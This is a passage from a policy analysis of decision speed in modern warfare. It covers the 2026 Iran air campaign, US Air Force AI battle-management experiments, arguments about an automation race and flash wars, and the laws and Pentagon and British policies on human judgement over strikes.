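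Counter-battery fire, or shooting back at enemy artillery, leaves less time. Suppose a gun fires for a minute and drives away a minute after it stops. Radar needs 15 seconds to trace the first shells back to the gun, and the return shells take a minute to arrive. That leaves 45 seconds to decide, aim and fire. The return shells may still hit the gun if a commander takes 15 seconds to approve the strike, but not if approval takes a minute.

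Armies already handle much of this by deciding in advance. American artillery staffs mark zones on a map for their radars, and shells heading for a zone with important friendly troops trigger an immediate request to fire back. Staffs can also mark places where nobody may fire. These rules approve strikes in batches, which suits a target like a gun that has just shown it is hostile by firing.

A small advantage in decision time matters much less in such a duel than it does for a drone already circling overhead, whose weapon arrives almost at once. If two batteries find each other at the same moment, and one fires after 60 seconds and the other after 75, the slower battery still fires 45 seconds before the first shells land on it. Which one survives then depends largely on how quickly each can drive away.

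### What limited the campaign in Iran

The Iran war is a good test of whether faster strikes win wars, because the attackers struck much faster than in earlier campaigns. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* explains why the pace changed during the war. After the first day, commanders were probably saving long-range missiles, which cost about $3.5 million each. The pace rose between the seventh and tenth days, once American aircraft could fly over much of Iran and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each.

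The pace then settled because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest and the original target list was running out. CSIS adds that staff need time to identify and validate new targets. Human checking may therefore have slowed the campaign somewhat, but CSIS does not name the final approval as a constraint.

Approving strikes faster does not replace weapons that a force has already fired. Cohen and Bertrand reported for CNN that the United States used at least 45 percent of its Precision Strike Missiles and nearly half of its Patriot interceptors in seven weeks. Boot, in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, says the Army used all its Precision Strike Missiles. Either way, the depletion is serious, because some stocks will take three years or more to rebuild, according to a CSIS study that The War Zone summarises.

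It is also hard to know what the strikes achieved. The Israeli military said it had disabled 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by the sixteenth day. But according to *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, the Washington Post later reported a CIA assessment that Iran still had about 75 percent of its prewar mobile launchers and 70 percent of its missiles. The title of Open Magazine's *Trump Claims Victory, But Intel Says Iran Retains Half Its Missile Power* gives another estimate. Part of the gap may come from what each side counts. A launcher trapped behind a collapsed tunnel entrance could be counted both as disabled and as one Iran still has, because it can be dug out.

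The Pentagon preferred to count launches, and Hegseth said on 19 March that ballistic missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 percent, KQ2 reports. CSIS lists the strikes on launchers and stocks, the loss of Iranian commanders, and a decision to save missiles as possible reasons. Crews that are afraid to leave their shelters also fire less, so hunting launchers quickly can help even when it destroys few of them. Nobody has shown how much of the fall this effect explains.

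The Cipher Brief notes that a crater where a nuclear plant stood does not show whether Iran had already moved the important parts. If damage assessment takes days, a force that strikes twice as fast will spend longer attacking without knowing what it has destroyed.

The favourable assessments rest mainly on how much the strikes destroyed. JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes US-Israeli military cooperation, says the campaign eliminated 82 percent of Iran's air defences, 85 percent of its defence industrial sites and most of its warships. In *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), JINSA also lists the goal of putting Iran's other known or suspected nuclear sites out of use as complete, though it wants monitoring to stop Iran rebuilding them. Boot agrees that the strikes weakened Iran's military, but notes that the government survived, nearly a thousand pounds of enriched uranium remained outside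 American control, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz.

Maximilian Bremer, a retired Air Force colonel, and Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center emphasize the strait most. In Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), they argue that the United States won a war of destruction high over Iran but lost a war of disruption near the sea. Cheap drones and missiles made the strait too dangerous for tankers, insurance effectively collapsed, and Washington wanted the disruption to end more than Tehran did. They argue that heavier bombing would not have changed this.

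Time did matter in the strait, which is 21 miles wide. A drone flying from the Iranian coast at 180 kilometres an hour could reach a tanker in the middle in less than six minutes. But Bremer and Grieco blame the lack of aircraft and cheap defences close by, since Iranian attacks had pushed American forces back. Faster approval would not have helped aircraft that were too far away to shoot.

Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, goes further and blames the Air Force's "obsession with high operating tempo" for the strikes on schools and hospitals. He calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes to consider each, but that would be true only if one person judged them all in turn. His historical argument is better: American bombing failed to win the Korean and Vietnam wars, and the 1999 campaign against Serbia did little damage to its hidden ground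 forces, although it helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo.

These failures suggest that fast strikes are not enough to win. They don't show that speed is unimportant, because a slower American campaign might have faced more missiles and lost more aircraft. The Iran war was also a bombing campaign by a much stronger power, whereas an army trying to stop an armoured advance could lose ground in an hour that it never gets back.

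### What the DASH experiments measured

The US Air Force has tried to measure how much software can speed up its staff. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas. Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

In the first, crews worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, according to ExecutiveGov, and the Air Force then compared this with their work using the new software. The software sped up decision-making seven-fold, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force said the software made no more mistakes than people did.

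The second, in July, tested choosing a weapon for an already identified target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in plans per minute at 400-fold.

Claude added that not all of the machine's plans were usable. For example, he says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software chose a weapon with an infrared seeker for a cloudy day. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

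The number of plans is a poor measure of useful speed if a person has to check them. At two minutes each, checking ten plans takes 20 minutes, longer than the human team took to write three. But if 70 percent are valid and the officer stops at the first good one, he or she needs less than three minutes on average. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is more than any staff could use.

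In the third experiment, in September, American, British and Canadian personnel worked on harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship. They took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

But that was the best of several tools, and its makers had reformatted all the data beforehand. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that the organisers deliberately gave people work outside their training and put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, and the people forgot parts of it. The 48 percent is therefore a poor guide to how experienced planners would do with familiar weapons. Col. John Ohlund, who directed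 the work, said none of the tools was ready for operations.

A follow-up in May 2026 combined three tools. One officer said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now do five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. That gain is smaller than 400-fold but probably closer to what a real staff would notice.

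The published results cover how quickly staffs produced plans and how many were sound, so they don't show whether the faster side would have won. They also give little support for removing the human. If software writes a plan in one minute and an officer spends five checking it, the whole job takes six minutes instead of 19, and a person still approves the plan.

### Whether a rival's automation leaves no choice

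Officials usually make the race argument in a sentence or two, as Kendall did when he said that a side with a human in the loop would lose. Heins, an Air Force major, set it out more fully in *Letting Go of the Loop* (2018), a student paper at the Naval War College. Heins expects that a weaker enemy will automate killing to act faster than the United States can respond, leaving the United States "no choice" but to do the same or risk losing.

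The argument that rivals force the pace holds only if a rival lets machines choose whom to attack, this gives it a large advantage, and copying it is the best response.

There is some evidence that Russia is developing weapons that can select their own targets. It has upgraded its Lancet attack drone with a module that can select targets from preset categories, according to Vision of Humanity, and its V2U drone can reportedly choose targets as well. Lancets have carried out more than 4,000 strikes since July 2022, but that total includes strikes from before the upgrade and does not show how often software picked the target. Russia also has a published strategy that includes drone swarms.

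The evidence about China comes mostly from displays. At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, the arms maker Norinco presented a brigade of armoured vehicles and drones run by AI. In 2026, a Chinese military university showed a 200-drone swarm in a broadcast. Heins cites Chinese light shows with more than a thousand drones. Keeping that many drones in formation takes impressive coordination, but it doesn't require them to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

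Official statements from China and Russia don't settle whether rivals are forcing the pace. In 2018 China told a UN meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined them as weapons that nobody could switch off and that learned beyond human expectations. This definition was so narrow that the ban would have covered few weapons anyone wanted. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would lead the world, but he was talking about AI in general, not about who approves a strike.

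The second step has much less support. Russia's target-selecting drones have not given it an obvious advantage over Ukraine, which builds similar ones. Jamming also explains much of the demand for such drones on both sides, so a country that copied them for fear of being slow would be adopting a technology meant largely for a different problem.

Whether a country should copy a rival's automation depends on what the rival has automated. If enemy drones choose their own targets and attack in large numbers, the defender may well need guns and interceptors that fire without waiting for approval. Letting its own drones choose which people to attack would not stop the incoming ones. Heins himself recommends starting with defence, partly because voters will accept it more easily.

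Software can also use its speed to win a fight without choosing the opponent. In August 2020 an AI called Falco beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. The simulation gave it complete information about the opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have. Even if software flies better than any pilot in real combat, a person can still decide that the other aircraft is an enemy before the dogfight begins.

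A rival that can fire a second salvo within ten minutes also gives the defender a good reason to hit its launchers before then. That is an argument for approving strikes on launchers quickly, but it doesn't apply to strikes on a factory or an officer's house, however automated the enemy is.

Governments don't always cite rivals' machines as the reason to move faster. When Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, he talked about adapting quickly, as Ukraine has done, and about bringing soldiers and engineers closer together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, does cite rivals, saying that adversaries will not pause for "theatrical debates". Palantir sells targeting software, so he has a commercial interest in governments agreeing with him.

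The race can also be partly self-fulfilling. Suppose two countries would each prefer to keep human approval as long as the other does. If each expects the other to drop it, both will, and each will take the other's decision as proof that it was right. Better information could prevent this, but it is hard to get. The same drone can strike with or without human approval depending on a software setting, and an inspector who checks the setting today can't know what it will be next week. If a country would prefer to drop human approval regardless of what its rival did, better information would not help, and only an enforceable agreement could.

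### When two fast systems meet

Automation may be dangerous when both sides have it, even if it helps each side separately. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre compares the danger to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 percent within minutes before they largely recovered. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre warns that there would be no outside authority to halt a "flash war" between automated weapons.

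Altmann and Sauer (2017) add in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that rivals cannot test their systems against each other in advance. Neither side will share its software, so each can only test against its own guess at the enemy's. Two programs that are reliable on their own may therefore interact unexpectedly, for example if one mistakes a glint of sunlight for a missile launch.

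Two opposing groups of armed drone boats might each be programmed to return fire automatically, a rule that looks purely defensive. A faulty sensor could then cause one boat to fire and set off a series of exchanges. If each exchange takes two seconds and an officer needs a minute to understand what is happening, there can be 30 exchanges before anyone intervenes.

Horowitz (2019), in *When Speed Kills*, examines how the speed of weapons can make a crisis more dangerous before any fighting starts. A government that expects to lose very quickly once fighting begins has a reason to attack first, or to hand more decisions to machines during the crisis. Fear of the weapons' speed is enough to cause this even if they don't malfunction, as in Watson's imagined crisis in the western Pacific.

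RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame about a future confrontation in East Asia (Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues, 2020, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*). Players for the United States, its allies and China controlled forces with advanced autonomous systems. They could change how much their machines did on their own, and some did so to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

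The game shows how such a crisis could go wrong, but it is only one game, and most of the weapons in it did not exist. The people who run such a game have to decide how the machines behave, so the result partly reflects their expectations. The finding about signalling may be more useful. A commander who switches to automatic fire as a warning also makes an accident more likely, and the enemy may read the switch as preparation for an attack.

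More recent experiments let AI models make the decisions. Arquilla describes a study in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London put three models through 21 simulated crises. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. That is alarming if leaders plan to follow a model's advice, but it concerns what the models chose rather than how quickly they chose it. More time would not necessarily have made their choices more restrained.

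In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) writes mainly about how fast armed forces adopt AI, and calls speed "a necessary but not sufficient condition for advantage". In her example, two allied teams receive the same intelligence, but one fires at once on the software's recommendation while the other waits for a human review. Kreps worries about wasted fuel and missed targets, but in a crisis the same mismatch could start a war. The enemy would probably hold the whole alliance responsible for a shot that only the team firing without review would have taken.

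### When slowness invites attack

A slow defence can also make war more likely. Suppose an attacker has 20 missiles and needs five hits to put an airbase out of action. The attack succeeds if the defenders approve each shot and stop 12 missiles, but fails if an automatic system stops 17. An attacker who knows this has less reason to try, so in this case the automatic system makes war less likely.

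This doesn't contradict the warnings about a flash war, because shooting down a missile kills nobody on the other side and so leaves that side nothing to avenge. The drone boats escalated because their rule allowed them to fire at each other. A rule that let them fire only at incoming weapons would have stopped the escalation, though some boats might have been lost while they waited for permission to shoot back. The rule would not prevent escalation if the system mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile.

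Slow retaliation is a harder problem because leaders who think a first strike could destroy their weapons before they can respond may want to launch on the first warning, which could be false. One answer is to automate the response. Russia still has Perimeter, a system built to launch nuclear weapons if the country's leaders are dead. Its defenders can argue that it lets leaders wait, since killing them would not prevent retaliation, but an error in the system could be catastrophic.

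A country can also make its weapons harder to destroy, so that nobody has to hurry. Iran did this by dispersing and hiding its launchers. After weeks of bombing by a much faster enemy, it still had thousands of missiles and attack drones, according to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, quoted by Fox News. By July, Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, thought Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. Bremer and Grieco judged the war a draw at best for the United States. On either view, Iran had withstood the faster side without matching its speed.

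## What law and current policy require when time is short

The law of war, American policy and British policy all require people to exercise judgement, but none of them requires a person to approve each engagement separately. How much judgement they require depends partly on how much time there is.

### Military necessity and speed

Military necessity has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech. The Lieber Code, the rules that Abraham Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863, limits it to measures that are both "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and lawful.

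An American military tribunal at Nuremberg took the same approach in 1948 in the Hostages case, the trial of German generals for crimes in the Balkans and Norway. The judges held that, subject to the laws of war, a force may compel an enemy to submit "with the least possible expenditure of time, life, and money". They added that necessity does not justify breaking a definite rule.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual defines military necessity as the principle that justifies the lawful measures needed to defeat the enemy "as quickly and efficiently as possible". The 2004 British manual allows only the lawful force required to make the enemy submit "at the earliest possible moment" and with the least loss of life and resources.

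On these definitions, the claim that faster killing is not a military necessity is too sweeping. The tribunal and both manuals allow an army to pursue an early victory, so speed can be a military advantage in itself. But the goal is to defeat the enemy quickly. Hitting a battery before it fires again may hasten that defeat, though striking a warehouse at noon instead of one o'clock seldom does. The claim is still right in one important respect, since a commander in a hurry cannot use necessity to excuse an unlawful attack.

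The judges in the Hostages Trial were lenient about urgent decisions. Gen. Lothar Rendulic had devastated Finnmark, in northern Norway, as his army retreated in 1944, because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him closely. With hindsight the judges saw no necessity for the destruction, but they acquitted him on that charge because, given the information he had, he could honestly have believed it was urgent. However, the rule he was accused of breaking, on destroying enemy property, has an exception for necessity, unlike the rule against attacking civilians.

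### What a hurried attacker must still check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". Britain, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, though the Pentagon accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

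When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The Pentagon's manual lists factors to weigh, including the risk to a force's own troops, the likely benefit to civilians, and the time, resources or money the precaution would take.

The law can therefore require a check for one target and not for another. Delaying a strike on a supply depot by ten minutes to check it makes almost no difference, but a destroyer captain does not have ten minutes to check an incoming missile. Better software should also raise the standard, because a staff that has saved hours of gathering data by hand will find it hard to argue that it had no time to look at a second satellite image.

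Defenders of fast targeting can answer that the definition includes military considerations, and that delay is a military disadvantage. Britain has also declared that the advantage of an attack means the advantage expected from the whole attack, not from its separate parts. That supports an air force that wants to hit every radar within a few minutes. But the advantage must still be concrete and direct, and disabling a radar before the bombers arrive fits that description much better than raising the daily number of strikes.

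Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. In April 1999 a NATO aircrew was attacking a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, when a passenger train came onto it. The first weapon hit the train. The crew then knew the train was there, but aimed a second weapon at another part of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal saw no basis for investigating the first strike. Its members disagreed about whether the second was reckless but agreed not to recommend an investigation.

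This duty does not require every weapon to be recallable, so it does not rule out drones that finish an attack after losing their link. But if the target is a truck on a busy road and the unit also has a fibre-optic drone that could reach it, the duty to choose the less harmful weapon may favour the fibre-optic drone, because its pilot can still turn it away.

### When the attacker creates the rush

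The treaty does not directly settle whether an attacker can use time pressure it created as an excuse. Read literally, the British definition favors the attacker, because having only 20 seconds counts as a circumstance no matter who caused it. An officer with 20 seconds may therefore have done everything feasible by taking a quick look.

But Article 57 also applies to the people who planned the attack. It covers a commander's decision to strike a thousand buildings in a day with too few reviewers, which the commander had days or weeks to make. The commander may therefore be at fault even if the officer with 20 seconds is not. The committee on the NATO bombing thought a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets.

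Similarly, under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state cannot plead necessity to excuse a breach if it helped cause the emergency. This is only an analogy, because feasibility determines whether a breach occurred in the first place.

A strict version of the rule would go too far, because nearly every attacker creates some time pressure by choosing when to fight. An army that launches a surprise attack, for example, will have to make quick decisions once the attack begins. A more workable test is whether the force could have checked the target earlier, or more slowly, without giving up anything important. A crew that drives a launcher out of a barn has forced the attacker to hurry. A claim that there was no time to check the school in Minab would be very weak, because the school was a fixed target.

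### Whether the law requires approval of each engagement

No widely ratified treaty requires a person to approve each engagement. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions imposes duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, but the protocol does not specify how long before impact they must decide or how many engagements one decision may cover.

The number of human judgements required depends largely on what counts as one attack. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, but does not specify how large a single attack can be. One careful judgement before launch may be enough if a mission by 20 drones is a single attack, but if each drone's dive is a separate attack, somebody must have judged each one.

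Article 51 of the protocol bars a force bombarding a town from treating several clearly separate military objectives there as one. Negotiators had area bombing in mind, and drones that hit only military vehicles do not quite do what the rule forbids. But the rule is meant to protect the people living between the targets, which is a good reason to be wary of a single approval to strike every military vehicle in a city.

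Lawyers disagree about how far ahead of a strike a person may decide to allow it. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, in "Out of the Loop" (2013), argue that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, because people can exercise the necessary judgement when they program and launch them. The Pentagon similarly holds that the law of war binds people and does not require a weapon to make legal decisions.

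Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016) that a state fails to exercise discretion when it lets a weapon that applies preset rules select whom to kill, even if the weapon makes few mistakes. They draw on administrative law, under which an official who has discretion generally may not decide every case by a rule fixed in advance. A weapon that applies preset rules cannot reconsider them when it encounters something its programmers did not foresee.

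Schmitt and Thurnher are closer to the law as states now apply it. Navies have used automatic defences for decades, and most governments have not called them unlawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument is more persuasive for attacks on people in towns, where a soldier surrendering or a family passing by after launch can change whether the strike is lawful. Their argument also counts against some forms of human approval, since an officer who accepts every recommendation at a glance exercises no discretion either.

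### The Pentagon's rule on human judgement

American policy also does not specify how much human involvement is required. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It contains no general rule that a human must be in the loop.

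According to the Congressional Research Service, the "appropriate" human judgement required by the directive means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. The US government has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible. Just Security lists the time available to engage as one factor that affects what is appropriate. A commander facing a missile can therefore rely on judgements made before the fight, but the directive sets no minimum standard for those judgements.

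Officials have repeatedly described the policy as stricter than it is. In 2021 Col. Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". Five years later a Pentagon official said that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official may have described current practice correctly, but commanders could change it without changing the directive.

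For many autonomous weapons, the directive requires three senior officials to approve the weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before the military fields it. These reviews happen long before a battle, so they don't delay or check individual strikes.

An autonomous weapon supervised by an operator is exempt from the senior review if its purpose is to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks" on a base with people in it or on a crewed ship or vehicle. It may select only equipment ("materiel") as targets. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and must allow appropriate human judgement.

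The directive partly addresses the worry that a force could use a defensive weapon to attack, because commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon for other purposes without specific approval. But it does not require materiel targets to be unoccupied, so a crewed aircraft or boat might qualify. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft with people aboard.

It also limits batch approval. An operator using a semi-autonomous weapon may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count as a target group. Drones told to attack any T-72 in a valley are operating as autonomous weapons and would normally need the senior review. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further input. A drone that has lost its link cannot request input, so it has to stop. If the tanks scatter before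 a swarm arrives, this requirement counts against hunting them one by one unless the commander had planned for it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) considers a significant loophole. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver. It is unclear how often weapons have needed the review. In 2019 a spokesperson reportedly said that none had, but by 2023 officials would not discuss specific weapons with campaigners, according to Breaking Defense. If the 2019 statement was accurate, the review had not delayed any American autonomous weapons by then.

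The directive covers only weapons, so it probably does not apply to Maven when the software just recommends targets. Yet much of the pressure on the people approving strikes comes from software of that kind.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also directs officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. That is closer to having a human on the loop than in it. The memorandum neither requires nor abolishes human approval of strikes.

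A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also feared that an enemy might trick a badly tested weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would stop letting American forces use its bases. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including any caused by targeting software's recommendations, and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

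Gallego's letter is mainly about the time needed to test a weapon, not the time an officer has to approve a strike. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, explain why saving time on testing can conflict with saving time on approval. Developers can retrain a model on new battlefield data faster than testers can evaluate the old version, and even a small change in the data can change the model's behavior. Skipping tests would get the newest version to soldiers sooner, but a force that also drops human approval needs the tests more, because nobody will be there to catch the model's mistakes. Wood and Hamilton would instead place legal and operational advisers inside the companies, so that review runs alongside development.

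Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, is less worried than Gallego about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December. Wood and Hamilton were still using the 2023 text on 23 September. The Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead with its new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Vincent lists no deadline for updating the directive, though the Pentagon must by law notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change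 to it. The 2023 text seems to remain in force, and nobody outside the government can say whether the new version will treat time pressure differently.

Other recent guidance does put pressure on people who cause delay. On 5 November Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The memo covers slow approvals for buying and fielding this equipment, not how quickly a soldier should fire at a drone. Recording the risks of delay is sensible because leaving a base unprotected is dangerous. But a force that records only those risks, and not the mistakes that reviewers prevent, will tend to conclude that review is a waste of time.

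### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump's memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that would write into law the existing senior review and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The framework would also require weapons to allow human supervision, give people a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The committee largely supported autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

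These rules would allow an automatic gun supervised by a ship's crew. They would be harder to meet with a drone flying beyond radio range, where nobody can intervene. An automatic abort or a timer that ends the mission might satisfy the requirement, depending on the final wording.

The records could be more useful than the general phrase about judgement if they also included approval times, which would help show whether forces lose targets while waiting for a person to approve a strike. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, but it would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds.

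According to NOTUS, the bill would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. This would cover decision-support software, which the directive mostly leaves out. But the bill does not define appropriate judgement, so an officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing a building could still claim to have exercised it.

### British policy and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 policy opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can be involved by supervising the weapon live or by setting the limits within which it operates. The policy therefore permits commanders to approve many strikes in advance by rule, such as when they let a ship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles.

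In May 2026 the British military was considering strikes without human approval, which Carns wanted to be possible "when required". The government may not need to amend the policy to allow them. That depends largely on whether the commander who sets the limits has to know who else is in the area.

International talks have not produced a stricter rule. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The UN had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but according to Just Security, the talks had not achieved their main goals by July 2026, partly because governments disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. About 30 countries have called for a ban, but the United States does not support one.

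The group did agree in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits suit a weapon that acts too quickly for anyone to approve each shot, because a commander can set them in advance. A short duration also leaves less time for the situation to change after the commander decides. But the agreed text is not binding and sets no figures, so one government could let a drone search for targets over an empty field for five minutes while another allows five hours over a town.
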